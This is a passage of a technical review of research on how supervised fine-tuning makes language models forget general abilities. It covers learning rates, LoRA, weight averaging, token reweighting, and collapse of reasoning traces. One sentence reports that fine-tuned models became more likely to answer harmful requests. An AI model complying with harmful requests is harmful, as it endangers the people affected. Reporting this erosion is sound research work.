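*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that forgetting depends on training settings. Lin and colleagues chose two tasks that open models do badly. MedCalc, the test of clinical calculations, has 10,100 training examples with worked solutions. In ESCI, the model classifies a product as an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Because 69% of the ESCI training examples are exact matches, the researchers averaged accuracy over the four classes, so a model that always answers "exact" scores only 25%.

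They trained with learning rates between $10^{-6}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$, for up to 20 passes through the data. From each run they kept the version with the best score on the new task, as a practitioner probably would, and tested it on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval. For MedCalc, the averages over Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were:

| Learning rate | MedCalc | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 55.8% | 38.1% |
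| $10^{-6}$ | 53.4% | 69.2% |

The higher learning rate raised the MedCalc score by 2.4 points and lowered the general ability score by 31. Lin and colleagues point out that many earlier reports of severe forgetting used rates of $5\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$. Scores fell less on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, perhaps because those need only a short answer.

The best learning rate depends on the task. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a programming model, on 395,000 mathematics examples, a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ worked best, and $5\times10^{-7}$ was low enough to limit learning. They did not test models larger than 8 billion weights.

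They support the experiments with a theorem. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new text by $\Delta$. Under their assumptions, the loss on text that the model already handled well rises by at most

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \;\le\; k_1\,\Delta + k_2\,\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is how far each step moves the model's predictions towards the training data, as a fraction of the full distance, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. A lower learning rate generally means a smaller $\lambda$. With invented values of $k_1=0.1$, $k_2=1$ and $\Delta=1$, cutting $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the ceiling from 0.6 to 0.2. No value of $\lambda$ can bring it below 0.1, because the first term does not contain $\lambda$. The theorem therefore never guarantees zero forgetting, which fits the experiments, where low rates reduced the damage but did not always remove it.

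Like the bound behind FINCH, this is an upper limit, not a prediction. The proof also replaces gradient descent with a simpler process that blends the model's predictions with the data, and assumes only a few tokens need to change much.

In a companion result, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of tokens per example that the model finds very unlikely. If a worked solution contains 16 such tokens and a bare label contains one, the label allows steps four times as large. This matches the ESCI results, where models trained to write only the label tolerated a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ about as well as $10^{-6}$, but models trained to write out their reasoning did not.

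As with FINCH, the experiments do not show whether small steps are better in themselves, because the fast and slow runs learned different amounts. Lin and colleagues kept the version with the best MedCalc score, so much of the forgetting in the faster runs may have happened while they gained the last point or two. Either way, the advice to use small steps holds for a practitioner who has time to train slowly.

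### Aggressive training on MedCalc

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with the 2% and 90% results. Its ordinary SFT is full fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, twice the higher rate in the table above, and its "Low-SFT" is the same training at $10^{-6}$. These are the MedCalc results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Countdown is a game of combining given numbers to reach a target number.

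| Method | MedCalc | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 13.3% | 73.8% | 41.9% | 22.5% |
| Ordinary SFT | 57.4% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-SFT | 54.4% | 66.5% | 31.7% | 4.7% |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 35.6% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Anchored Learning | 56.3% | 68.3% | 35.6% | 9.6% |

After ordinary SFT, the model solved 2 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Its MMLU-Pro score was about what it would get by guessing on a test where most questions have ten options. Low-SFT avoided most of this loss, though it scored 3 points lower than ordinary SFT on MedCalc. The model still lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro and most of its ability at Countdown, so a low learning rate doesn't fully prevent forgetting.

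Scores this low probably reflect more than lost knowledge. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems, its MMLU-Pro score fell to 3.1%. A model guessing at random would get about 10%, so this one must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise. Even after Low-SFT, a model could carry the style of its training data into other tasks. When Wang and colleagues asked the Low-SFT model to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77, it began defining variables as in iGSM and then wrote a false equation. The original model had found a correct solution, 77 + 56 − 55.

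The KL penalty did surprisingly badly. It penalizes the model for moving its predictions away from the original model's, but only on the medical training examples, so it hinders learning medicine and does little to protect programming. Scholz and colleagues saw the same weakness in EAFT. Lin and colleagues also found almost no benefit from a KL penalty, although theirs was 200 times weaker.

Anchored Learning, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, first runs ordinary SFT to the end and keeps the damaged model as a guide. It then returns to the original model and trains it in rounds. Each round has a fixed target, the anchor, which lies between the current model and the guide:

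$$z_{\text{anchor}} = (1-\alpha)\,z_{\text{current}} + \alpha\,z_{\text{SFT}}$$

Here $z$ stands for the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. The method trains for five rounds of five passes through the data, and computes a new anchor from the updated model between rounds. This is a form of self-distillation because the targets come from versions of the same model.

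Wang and colleagues prove that each anchor stays close to the current model, but this does not explain why the model keeps its general ability. In a variant that mixes probabilities instead of scores, a model that matched every anchor exactly would lose half of what remained of its original prediction in each round. After five rounds, only 1/32 would be left, and the model would be almost identical to the guide, which has lost its ability to program. But the proof covers only the training examples. The method more likely works because nothing pulls the model towards the guide's bad answers on programming prompts.

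Anchored Learning scored 1.9 points higher than Low-SFT on MedCalc and about 3 points higher on the average of six general tests. But it typically takes 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as ordinary SFT, so lowering the learning rate is much more efficient on this task.

On other tasks, models learned too little at the low learning rate. Llama-3.2-3B reached 100% on iGSM with ordinary SFT and 99.4% with Anchored Learning, but only 64.8% with Low-SFT. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on IFEval-style instructions, ordinary SFT raised its score from 39.8% to 69.4%, while Low-SFT raised it only to 44.9%.

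Ordinary SFT was also fairly harmless in the IFEval experiment. A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ lowered the general average by 5.5 points, compared with 54 points on MedCalc. This may be partly because the published IFEval benchmark has only about 500 prompts, so a pass through it takes far fewer steps than a pass through MedCalc. The content may also matter, since following varied instructions is closer to what the model already does.

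A low learning rate also gives little protection to skills the model has just learned. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on iGSM, MedCalc and IFEval, in that order. With Low-SFT, its iGSM score fell from 93.0% to 62.2% after MedCalc and to 33.0% after IFEval. With Anchored Learning, it fell from 93.6% to 88.4% and then to 70.0%. A hospital that plans to update its model with new material every few months should retest it on the earlier material after each update.

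### When a lower rate made things worse

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that seems to contradict all this. Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by a larger model. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% after one pass at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, and to 40.5% after one pass at the lower rate of $10^{-5}$.

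This seems to have happened because general ability fell and then recovered, and the slower run stopped near the lowest point. The third column of the table below is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough measure of how far training could have moved the weights. It ignores the gradual changes in the learning rate during each run.

| Peak learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps, in thousandths | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
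|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 80 | 0.8 | 82.2% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 20 | 1.0 | 68.2% | 40.8% | 35.6% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 160 | 1.6 | 88.9% | 69.4% | 41.6% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 40 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 69.5% | 45.4% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 80 | 4.0 | 90.5% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 640 | 32 | 95.3% | 74.2% | 68.4% |

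The slow run's scores at 160 steps are nearly the same as the fast run's at 40. The lower learning rate seems mainly to have made the model go through much the same changes more slowly.

The score was lowest after 20 steps, when the model had learned to write long reasoning but not to finish it. Its answers to MMLU-Pro questions averaged about 27,000 tokens at that point, compared with fewer than 1,000 before training. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many answers were probably cut off. By step 40, the average was down to about 7,000 tokens and the score was above its starting level.

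This also helps reconcile the results with those of Lin and colleagues, who used a lower learning rate but trained for much longer. Their MedCalc runs took about 630 steps per pass, so 20 passes at $10^{-6}$ come to 12.6 thousandths on the same rough measure, about 16 times the figure for a single pass at $10^{-5}$ in the reasoning study.

The starting models also differed. Qwen3-14B-Base had not been instruction-tuned, so a rise in its IFEval score may reflect a new skill rather than a recovered one. Wang and colleagues started from models that could already follow instructions, and fine-tuning could weaken that ability. It would be risky to assume that a medical fine-tune of such a model will recover the ability with more training.

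Ren and colleagues also found limits to the recovery. Training on short human solutions of mixed quality lowered the 14B model's score on a programming test from 37.5% to 20.4%, even after all eight passes. A model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse on every test. When training ran for 16 passes at a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$, scores fell again, including in mathematics. The models also became more likely to answer harmful requests, even as their reasoning improved.

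Someone who fine-tunes a model should therefore test its general ability several times during training. A single test at the end cannot show whether the run should have been longer or shorter.

### Giving difficult tokens less weight

Lin and colleagues also compared several remedies at two learning rates. The table gives MedCalc accuracy and then the general average for the same three models as before.

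| Method | At $10^{-6}$ | At $5\times10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4% / 69.2% | 55.8% / 38.1% |
| Penalty on distance from the original weights | 50.6% / 69.7% | 55.5% / 39.5% |
| FLOW, which gives difficult examples less weight | 46.9% / 69.2% | 55.3% / 45.0% |
| TALR, which gives difficult tokens less weight | 50.1% / 71.7% | 54.2% / 50.2% |
| Averaging with the original weights | 19.8% / 72.7% | 40.1% / 64.4% |
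| LoRA | 18.1% / 49.0% | 26.6% / 48.3% |

Ordinary SFT at the lower learning rate did better on the general tests than every remedy tried at the higher rate. Only averaging came close, and it lost 13 points on MedCalc.

TALR, short for token-adaptive loss reweighting, is the remedy that Lin and colleagues propose. It chooses a weight $w_i$ for each token by minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \tau\sum_i w_i\log w_i$$

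where $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and the weights add up to 1. The first sum favours tokens with a low loss, and the second stops a few tokens from taking all the weight. The solution is proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token. In practice the method uses $p_i^{1/\tau}$ directly, with a minimum of 0.01. If $\tau=0.5$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and a token with probability 0.05 gets the minimum.

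EAFT, the entropy-based method of Diao and colleagues, would leave many of those difficult tokens at full weight, as it does whenever the model is unsure what comes next. TALR reduces the weight of every unlikely token. In medical data, those tokens can be exactly what the model is meant to learn, such as the number in a conversion factor for opioid doses, an example Lin and colleagues highlight. TALR relies on such tokens becoming more likely as the model learns the text around them, which raises their weight. On MedCalc, the share of tokens with a probability below 0.05 was close to zero by the second pass.

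At the higher rate, TALR helped: it raised general ability by 12 points and lowered the MedCalc score by less than 2. At the lower rate, it raised general ability by 2.5 points and lowered the MedCalc score by 3.3, so whether it was worth using depends on whether general ability or MedCalc performance matters more.

The method is also sensitive to $\tau$, which it sets in each batch to the median of the examples' average losses. Fixing $\tau$ at 1 cut Qwen3-4B's best MedCalc score from 58.3% with the adaptive $\tau$ to 21.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to excessively small weights on difficult tokens. But under their formula, a $\tau$ below 1 makes those weights even smaller, so their explanation works only if the median loss was usually above 1. That seems unlikely when the models already predicted most tokens with near certainty.

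### LoRA

The test was unfair to LoRA, which looks like the worst remedy in the table, because the learning rate was probably too low. On MedCalc, Qwen2.5-3B scored 12.6% with LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and 49.5% with full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues measured 13.3% for the instruction-tuned version of that model before any fine-tuning on the task, so LoRA had apparently taught it nothing. With LoRA at $5\times10^{-6}$, the 3B model scored 17.3%, which suggests that even this higher rate was too low.

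LoRA needs a higher learning rate because, by a rough calculation, the same rate changes each weight less than in full fine-tuning. The first step of AdamW moves each trainable number by about the learning rate $\eta$, so full fine-tuning changes every weight by about $\eta$. In the earlier example of a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a LoRA rank of 16, LoRA's correction to a weight is a sum of 16 products. Each multiplies a number in $\theta_B$, which has just moved from zero to about $\eta$ in size, by a number in $\theta_A$, which usually starts no larger than 1/64. Even if we double the sum, as many implementations do, the correction is at most $\eta/2$ and typically less than a tenth of $\eta$. LoRA users commonly choose rates around $10^{-4}$, a hundred times the lower rate in this test.

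Gemma3-4B's general score with LoRA is also suspicious. It was 0.1241 at both learning rates, although the MedCalc score rose from 22.3% to 38.6%. Models trained at different learning rates rarely get the same score to four decimal places, so this may be an evaluation error. The score lowers LoRA's general average considerably.

Better evidence comes from Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, a comparison of methods that train only a small number of parameters. Biderman and colleagues had reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and forgets less. Huang and colleagues tested how good that exchange is. These are the changes, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-7B after SFT:

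| Method | Mathematics | General tests after mathematics | Medicine | General tests after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +15.3 | −12.7 | +7.3 | −12.6 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | +7.0 | −5.3 | +0.8 | −10.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +10.1 | −8.8 | +3.1 | −11.5 |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | +11.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.6 |

In mathematics, LoRA reduced forgetting compared with full fine-tuning, but the model also learned less. In medicine, LoRA produced less than half the gain of full fine-tuning and nearly as much forgetting. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, medical accuracy fell at every LoRA rank, and at rank 8 the general average fell by 28.8 points, almost as much as with full fine-tuning. The Llama figures need some caution because the paper's table lists two different general scores for the model before fine-tuning.

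Orthogonal fine-tuning did better than LoRA on this model. The version in the table learned more mathematics than LoRA at rank 32 and forgot less than a third as much, while training fewer parameters. The method multiplies each weight matrix by a learned rotation instead of adding a correction. The rotation changes the direction of the matrix's outputs but not their size, and Huang and colleagues suggest that preserving this structure protects earlier abilities.

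The number of trainable weights does not by itself determine how much a model forgets. Huang and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning instead of SFT. Training on mathematics raised its mathematics score by 12.3 points and its general average by 1.7. Training on medicine did not improve its medical performance and lowered its general average by 3.8 points.

### Averaging the old and new weights

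Weight averaging needs no further training. It combines the original model and the fine-tuned one, weight by weight:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The two-weight toy model shows how this can help. Training moved the weights from $(1,1)$, where the old loss was 0 and the new loss was 2, to $(3,1)$, where the old loss was 2 and the new loss was 0. Halfway between, at $(2,1)$, both losses are 0.5, so their sum is 1 instead of 2. The sum is lower because a loss that curves upwards rises slowly at first. In a large network, two sets of weights that are far apart may have worse models between them, so the method is safest when fine-tuning has not moved the model far.

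Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its starting model has had mixed results. Huang and colleagues found that, for methods such as LoRA and orthogonal fine-tuning, the average was often a better compromise than either model alone. Harmon and colleagues tried it on two models that had been trained much more heavily, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B. Mixing in even a small share of the original weights made both models worse, OpenThinker3-7B severely. They suspect that the weights had drifted too far apart. Averaging did give small overall gains with an earlier model, OpenThinker-7B.

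In the MedCalc comparison, averaging raised general ability from 38.1% to 64.4% at the higher learning rate. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate beat that result on both MedCalc and the general tests, for all three models. Averaging is therefore most useful when someone else has already fine-tuned the model and retraining is not an option.

### Adding general data

Replay prevented forgetting entirely in the toy model, but it requires the original training data, which companies rarely publish. Wang and colleagues left replay out of their comparison for that reason.

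A common substitute is to add general instruction data from another source, but Thede and colleagues found no reliable benefit from it. Half of their legal training mixture was general data, yet Llama still lost 13.5% of its ability to follow instructions. Removing the general half increased the loss in some abilities and reduced it in others. Replacing the whole legal mixture with Tulu 3, a large public collection of general training examples, did not reduce forgetting overall. Models kept more of their ability to produce a required output format but lost slightly more ability in mathematics and reasoning.

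This is evidence against mixing in whatever general data is available, but not against replay. Tulu 3 was new material for these models, with its own style and mistakes, so training on it can also overwrite what they knew. True replay uses text that the model has already learned to predict. If the original training data is unavailable, the nearest equivalent is to have the model answer varied general prompts before fine-tuning and to mix those answers into the new data.

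## Why long reasoning suffers most, and whether it is erased

Fine-tuning can leave a model's multiple-choice scores almost unchanged and still ruin its ability to work through a long mathematics problem. This is partly because a long solution gives the model more places to go wrong. Fine-tuning may also teach the model to skip its working, or to imitate a style of reasoning that it does badly.

### How small errors add up

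Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If a single wrong step makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is $p^n$. The table compares a model that gets 98% of steps right with the same model after fine-tuning has lowered this to 95%.

| Steps in the problem | Correct answers at 98% per step | Correct answers at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|
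| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% |
| 30 | 55% | 21% |
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% |

On a benchmark of one-step questions, the score would fall by 3 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. On ten-step problems, the same damage would lower the score by 22 points. The gap between the damaged and undamaged models is widest at around 30 steps and then narrows, because even the undamaged model rarely solves the longest problems. The damage can therefore go unnoticed on a very hard test as well as on a very easy one. The same arithmetic applies to a legal question that requires following several cross-references.

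Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete. If it has to succeed with probability $s$, the limit in steps is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For even odds, a model can manage 34 steps at 98% reliability but only 13 at 95%.

### Why real models depart from the formula

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, whatever came before it, and that the model never corrects a mistake, but neither is true of real models.

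Sinha and colleagues gave seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got the first sum right almost every time. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more often than not. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a mistake would have taken about 69 turns to become that likely.

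The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the record had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text does some harm by itself. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did. The researchers explain this by noting that language models learn to continue a text as it has gone so far, and a text full of mistakes usually contains more of them. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect.

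*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar dependence between neighbouring steps. Models made an error on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one and on 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Only the 3.1% rate enters the formula for a faultless chain, because every step in such a chain follows a correct one. At that rate, ten steps succeed 73% of the time. The higher rate makes it harder for a model to recover after a mistake.

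Self-correction works in the model's favour. If a model notices and fixes a share $c$ of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = 1-(1-p)(1-c)$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right and fixes 60% of its mistakes ends up with 98% of steps correct, so it solves 82% of ten-step problems. If fine-tuning removes only the habit of checking, that score falls to 60%. A test that marks only final answers can't show whether the model has stopped checking its work or has become worse at each step.

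It also matters what counts as a step. If every token had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token answer would be right only 37% of the time, yet models routinely write much longer correct answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) explains this by separating a few key tokens, which hold the answer together, from all the others:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

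Here $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, $e_{\text{key}}$ is their error rate, and $e_{\text{non}}$ is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has ten key tokens. If the model gets each of them wrong 2% of the time and almost never errs elsewhere, the solution is right about 82% of the time. Fine-tuning could therefore do serious damage by changing a few decisions per solution, while barely changing the average loss over the whole text.

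### Training on bare answers

Many fine-tuning datasets pair each question with an answer but leave out the reasoning. The loss is therefore lower when the model assigns a high probability to the answer immediately after the question. A model that usually reasons first assigns it a low probability at that point, so training pushes the model to skip the reasoning.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, studied this in four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Such models normally write a reasoning trace, which markers separate from the final answer. The researchers used LoRA to train the models on chemistry questions whose answers included a short explanation but no trace, and tested them 20 times during training. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, non-empty and separable from the answer. Ordinary SFT could quickly reduce the share of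 responses with a valid trace. In several cases, accuracy stayed high on the responses that still had one.

This suggests that the models had mostly stopped reasoning rather than become much worse at it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the questions that still prompted a trace may have been the easier ones. But the remedy used by Twist and colleagues supports the same reading. They excluded the parts of each example where the trace was missing from the loss, so training no longer rewarded the model for omitting it. This preserved much of the reasoning without any teacher-written traces.

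Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied models that reason step by step when prompted. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions (MedQA), questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA) or GSM8K. The MedQA and CosmosQA data contained only answers. The GSM8K data included worked steps, because they had struggled to improve accuracy on it with answers alone.

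All three models did worse on GSM8K after fine-tuning when asked to reason step by step. Across the tests, the smaller models declined more, and Lobo and colleagues suggest this is because larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. Llama's step-by-step accuracy fell at every LoRA rank they tried. The GPT models usually improved when asked for the answer alone, so the harm to them was specific to written reasoning. The researchers trained Llama with a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights, so their results do not show how much full fine-tuning would have harmed it.

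In one of their examples of the damage, the original and fine-tuned Llama both gave the wrong answer to a question about a contact-lens wearer with a painful eye and blurry vision. The original considered his age, job, asthma and symptoms and argued for herpes simplex keratitis, but then carelessly picked the option for herpes zoster. The fine-tuned model didn't reason about the case, and wrote step after step that repeated his complaint and called it serious.

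Lobo and colleagues also tested faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning determines the answer. They altered the reasoning in three ways and checked whether the model still gave the same answer.

| Test | Change to the reasoning | Result if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | It stops after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps | The answer often changes |
| Filler substitution | Dots replace the later steps | The answer often changes |
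| Paraphrasing | New wording replaces some of the steps | The answer stays the same |

After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, Llama's reasoning generally became less faithful on all three tests. Fine-tuning had little effect on the faithfulness of the GPT models, although many of GPT-4's steps seemed to have little influence on its answers anyway. These tests can't easily distinguish reasoning that the model doesn't use from reasoning that is empty. If the later steps only repeat the patient's complaint, removing them takes away no information, so the answer will stay the same.

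Checking its own work seems to be an important part of what a model can lose. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds training data for reasoning models, tested this on 12,000 examples of long reasoning, in which the model often goes back over its work and tries another approach. Removing those passages before training lowered scores by 49.1% on average, relative to training on the full examples. The edited examples were also shorter, and the project found that length helped in its own right, so the loss of checking may not explain the whole drop.

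Even training data that includes step-by-step working does not always protect a model from forgetting. *CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 GSM8K problems in a step-by-step format. The model's average score on MMLU and two other general tests, when asked to reason step by step, fell from 63.4% to 48.9%. Gemma 3 4B's average fell less, from 59.2% to 52.5%. The models did not write the working in those examples themselves, and other evidence suggests that this matters.

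### Learning another model's style

In experiments from 2026, researchers used LoRA to train Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on answers that other models had written to everyday requests, a simple form of off-policy distillation. They tested each student on 200 questions from each of MMLU, IFEval, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some got much worse at MATH-500 and the olympiad problems. The loss varied a lot between student-teacher pairs. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. The everyday requests included a few simple mathematics questions, but removing them made no difference. The researchers then tested four explanations.

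Imitating a weak teacher can't fully explain why the students got worse, because Qwen models also declined when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. A line fitted to the losses across many student–teacher pairs also predicted a substantial loss even when the teacher and student were equally capable.

How much ability a student model lost was only weakly related to how hard the teacher's text was for it to predict, although hard-to-predict text would produce a high loss and large, erratic changes to the weights. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher were harder to predict than chat answers but did much less harm. This qualifies the idea behind FINCH, which lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. A high loss allows more damage, but how much occurs seems to depend on the content of the text.

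The third explanation was that training had in effect added random noise to the weights, which would make a student reason badly on every prompt. To test this, the researchers trained students on a mixture in which half the examples were labeled "mode A" and contained the student's own answers, while the other half were labeled "mode B" and contained the teacher's. Afterwards the students did as well as before in mode A and badly in mode B, so the damage was not general noise. However, the mode A examples were themselves a form of replay, and they may have protected an ability that the teacher's text alone would have harmed.

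The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the students had adopted a style of reasoning they were bad at using. Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and formal notation, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning had taught these models to solve problems in their own style, and that practice may not carry over to another.

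The best evidence that the ability was not erased is how easily it came back. Student models that had learned from Llama-3.1-8B usually regained their scores quickly after brief training on general chat answers they had written before their scores fell, even though those answers could hardly have taught them olympiad mathematics.

A second experiment needed no further training. The researchers began each solution with some of the original Qwen's text and let the damaged Qwen continue. Because these openings give away part of the solution and would help any model, the researchers also gave them to Llama models for comparison. The damaged Qwen improved much faster than the Llama models.

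The researchers also trained two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, then switched it on for the test. These models lost less ability. This seems to conflict with the results of Twist and colleagues, whose models stopped reasoning after training on answers without traces. The difference is probably that a model with reasoning switched off already omits the trace, so training doesn't reward it for learning to stop reasoning in general.

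Putting examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training, then removing them for the test, also gave some protection. The examples already make the model more likely to write in the teacher's style, so training needs to change the weights less. This helped Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 more than Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B. Examples from a model other than the teacher never helped.

Models trained on their own answers, rewritten in pirate speech, lost little or nothing except on IFEval, which directly penalises some matters of style. So unfamiliar vocabulary is not enough to cause the damage. The harm more likely comes from the structure of the reasoning, such as how the model divides up a problem and when it checks its work.

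Because LoRA can change a model only in limited ways, the researchers repeated the main tests with full fine-tuning on the students below 100 billion weights. The Qwen students again got worse only in mode B, and training on their own earlier answers fully restored their performance. Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes and recovered only partly. The researchers suggest that it may have trouble distinguishing its own text from that of the smaller model in its family, but they acknowledge that this does not explain why LoRA caused no such problem. The result comes from only one model, but it is worth taking seriously when planning full fine-tuning.

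### Erased or out of reach

An ability is out of reach if the weights still support it but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. It is erased if the model would have to learn it again. Many cases probably fall in between, with most of an ability intact and some of it damaged.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued early on, in 2024, that the older abilities are out of reach rather than erased. According to Ki and colleagues' summary, a model has to infer the type of task from the prompt, and fine-tuning skews that inference towards the tasks in the new data. The model then attempts the wrong task, which suppresses the older ability. This account fits the coding model that answered a question about a president by writing a program. It also fits the mode A result, where a label in the prompt was enough to bring the old reasoning back.

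The largest recoveries come from *HyperRepair*, which started with LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on narrow tasks. The scores below are on MATH, the 5,000-problem test from which MATH-500 is drawn.

| Model | Training data | Before | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supreme Court cases to classify | 39.3% | 0.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hate speech to classify | 39.3% | 0.0% | 37.2% |
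| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading comprehension | 39.3% | 33.4% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supreme Court cases to classify | 19.9% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hate speech to classify | 19.9% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 19.9% | 0.0% | 8.2% |

A score of 0.0% on 5,000 problems means at most two correct answers. A model that guessed a small whole number every time would probably do better, so the fine-tuned models had most likely stopped writing answers that the scoring program could recognise. The Qwen model fine-tuned to classify hate speech still scored 67.4% on MMLU, down from 71.8% before fine-tuning. That test compares the probabilities of the answer options, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

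Scores on short-answer tests sometimes fell too. After the Supreme Court training, Qwen's MMLU score dropped to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Training on short answers also did not always ruin performance on problems that need long ones. After training on medical multiple-choice questions, Qwen scored 40.2% on MATH, slightly higher than before.

The repair does not change the fine-tuned model's weights. A small side network, with about 0.13% as many weights as the model, takes the model's internal states as input and adds a correction just before the model computes its token probabilities. A gate reduces the correction when the prompt belongs to the new domain. Qwen's score on classifying the Supreme Court cases therefore fell only slightly, from 68.3 to 67.7.

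Another network, the hypernetwork, generates the side network in a single pass from the differences between the fine-tuned model's internal activity and the original's on 150 general prompts. It was trained on other fine-tuned versions of the same original model, so repairing a new one takes under a minute and requires no further training.

Part of this is strong evidence that the mathematical ability was still there, since a side network this small could hardly have learned to solve competition problems without using what the larger model computes. But the side networks and the hypernetwork were trained on labelled general examples, including 7,466 training problems from MATH itself. Qwen's score of 43.9% is also higher than it was before any damage, so the repair must have added something, even if only practice with the test's format. A useful control would be to attach such a network to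 the undamaged model and measure how much its score rises.

The repair also worked unevenly. The Supreme Court training had lowered Qwen's score on HumanEval from 56.1% to 22.6%, and the repair raised it only to 32.9%. On MBPP, another programming test, the score had fallen from 63.8% to 36.0% after fine-tuning, and the repair lowered it further, to 29.0%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen models on mathematics, by SFT or reinforcement learning, and saved eight copies during training to look for lost ability. The final copy failed to solve many problems that an earlier copy had solved. After SFT on Qwen2.5-7B, this happened with 16.8% of the problems in MATH-500 and 56.1% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

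The GPQA figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. The questions have four options, and the final model scored 25.3%, no better than chance. Eight independent guesses would include at least one correct answer 90% of the time, but the last guess would be right only 25% of the time, so pure guessing would produce a figure of about 65%, higher than the one Li and colleagues found. The MATH-500 figure is more convincing because its answers are hard to guess.

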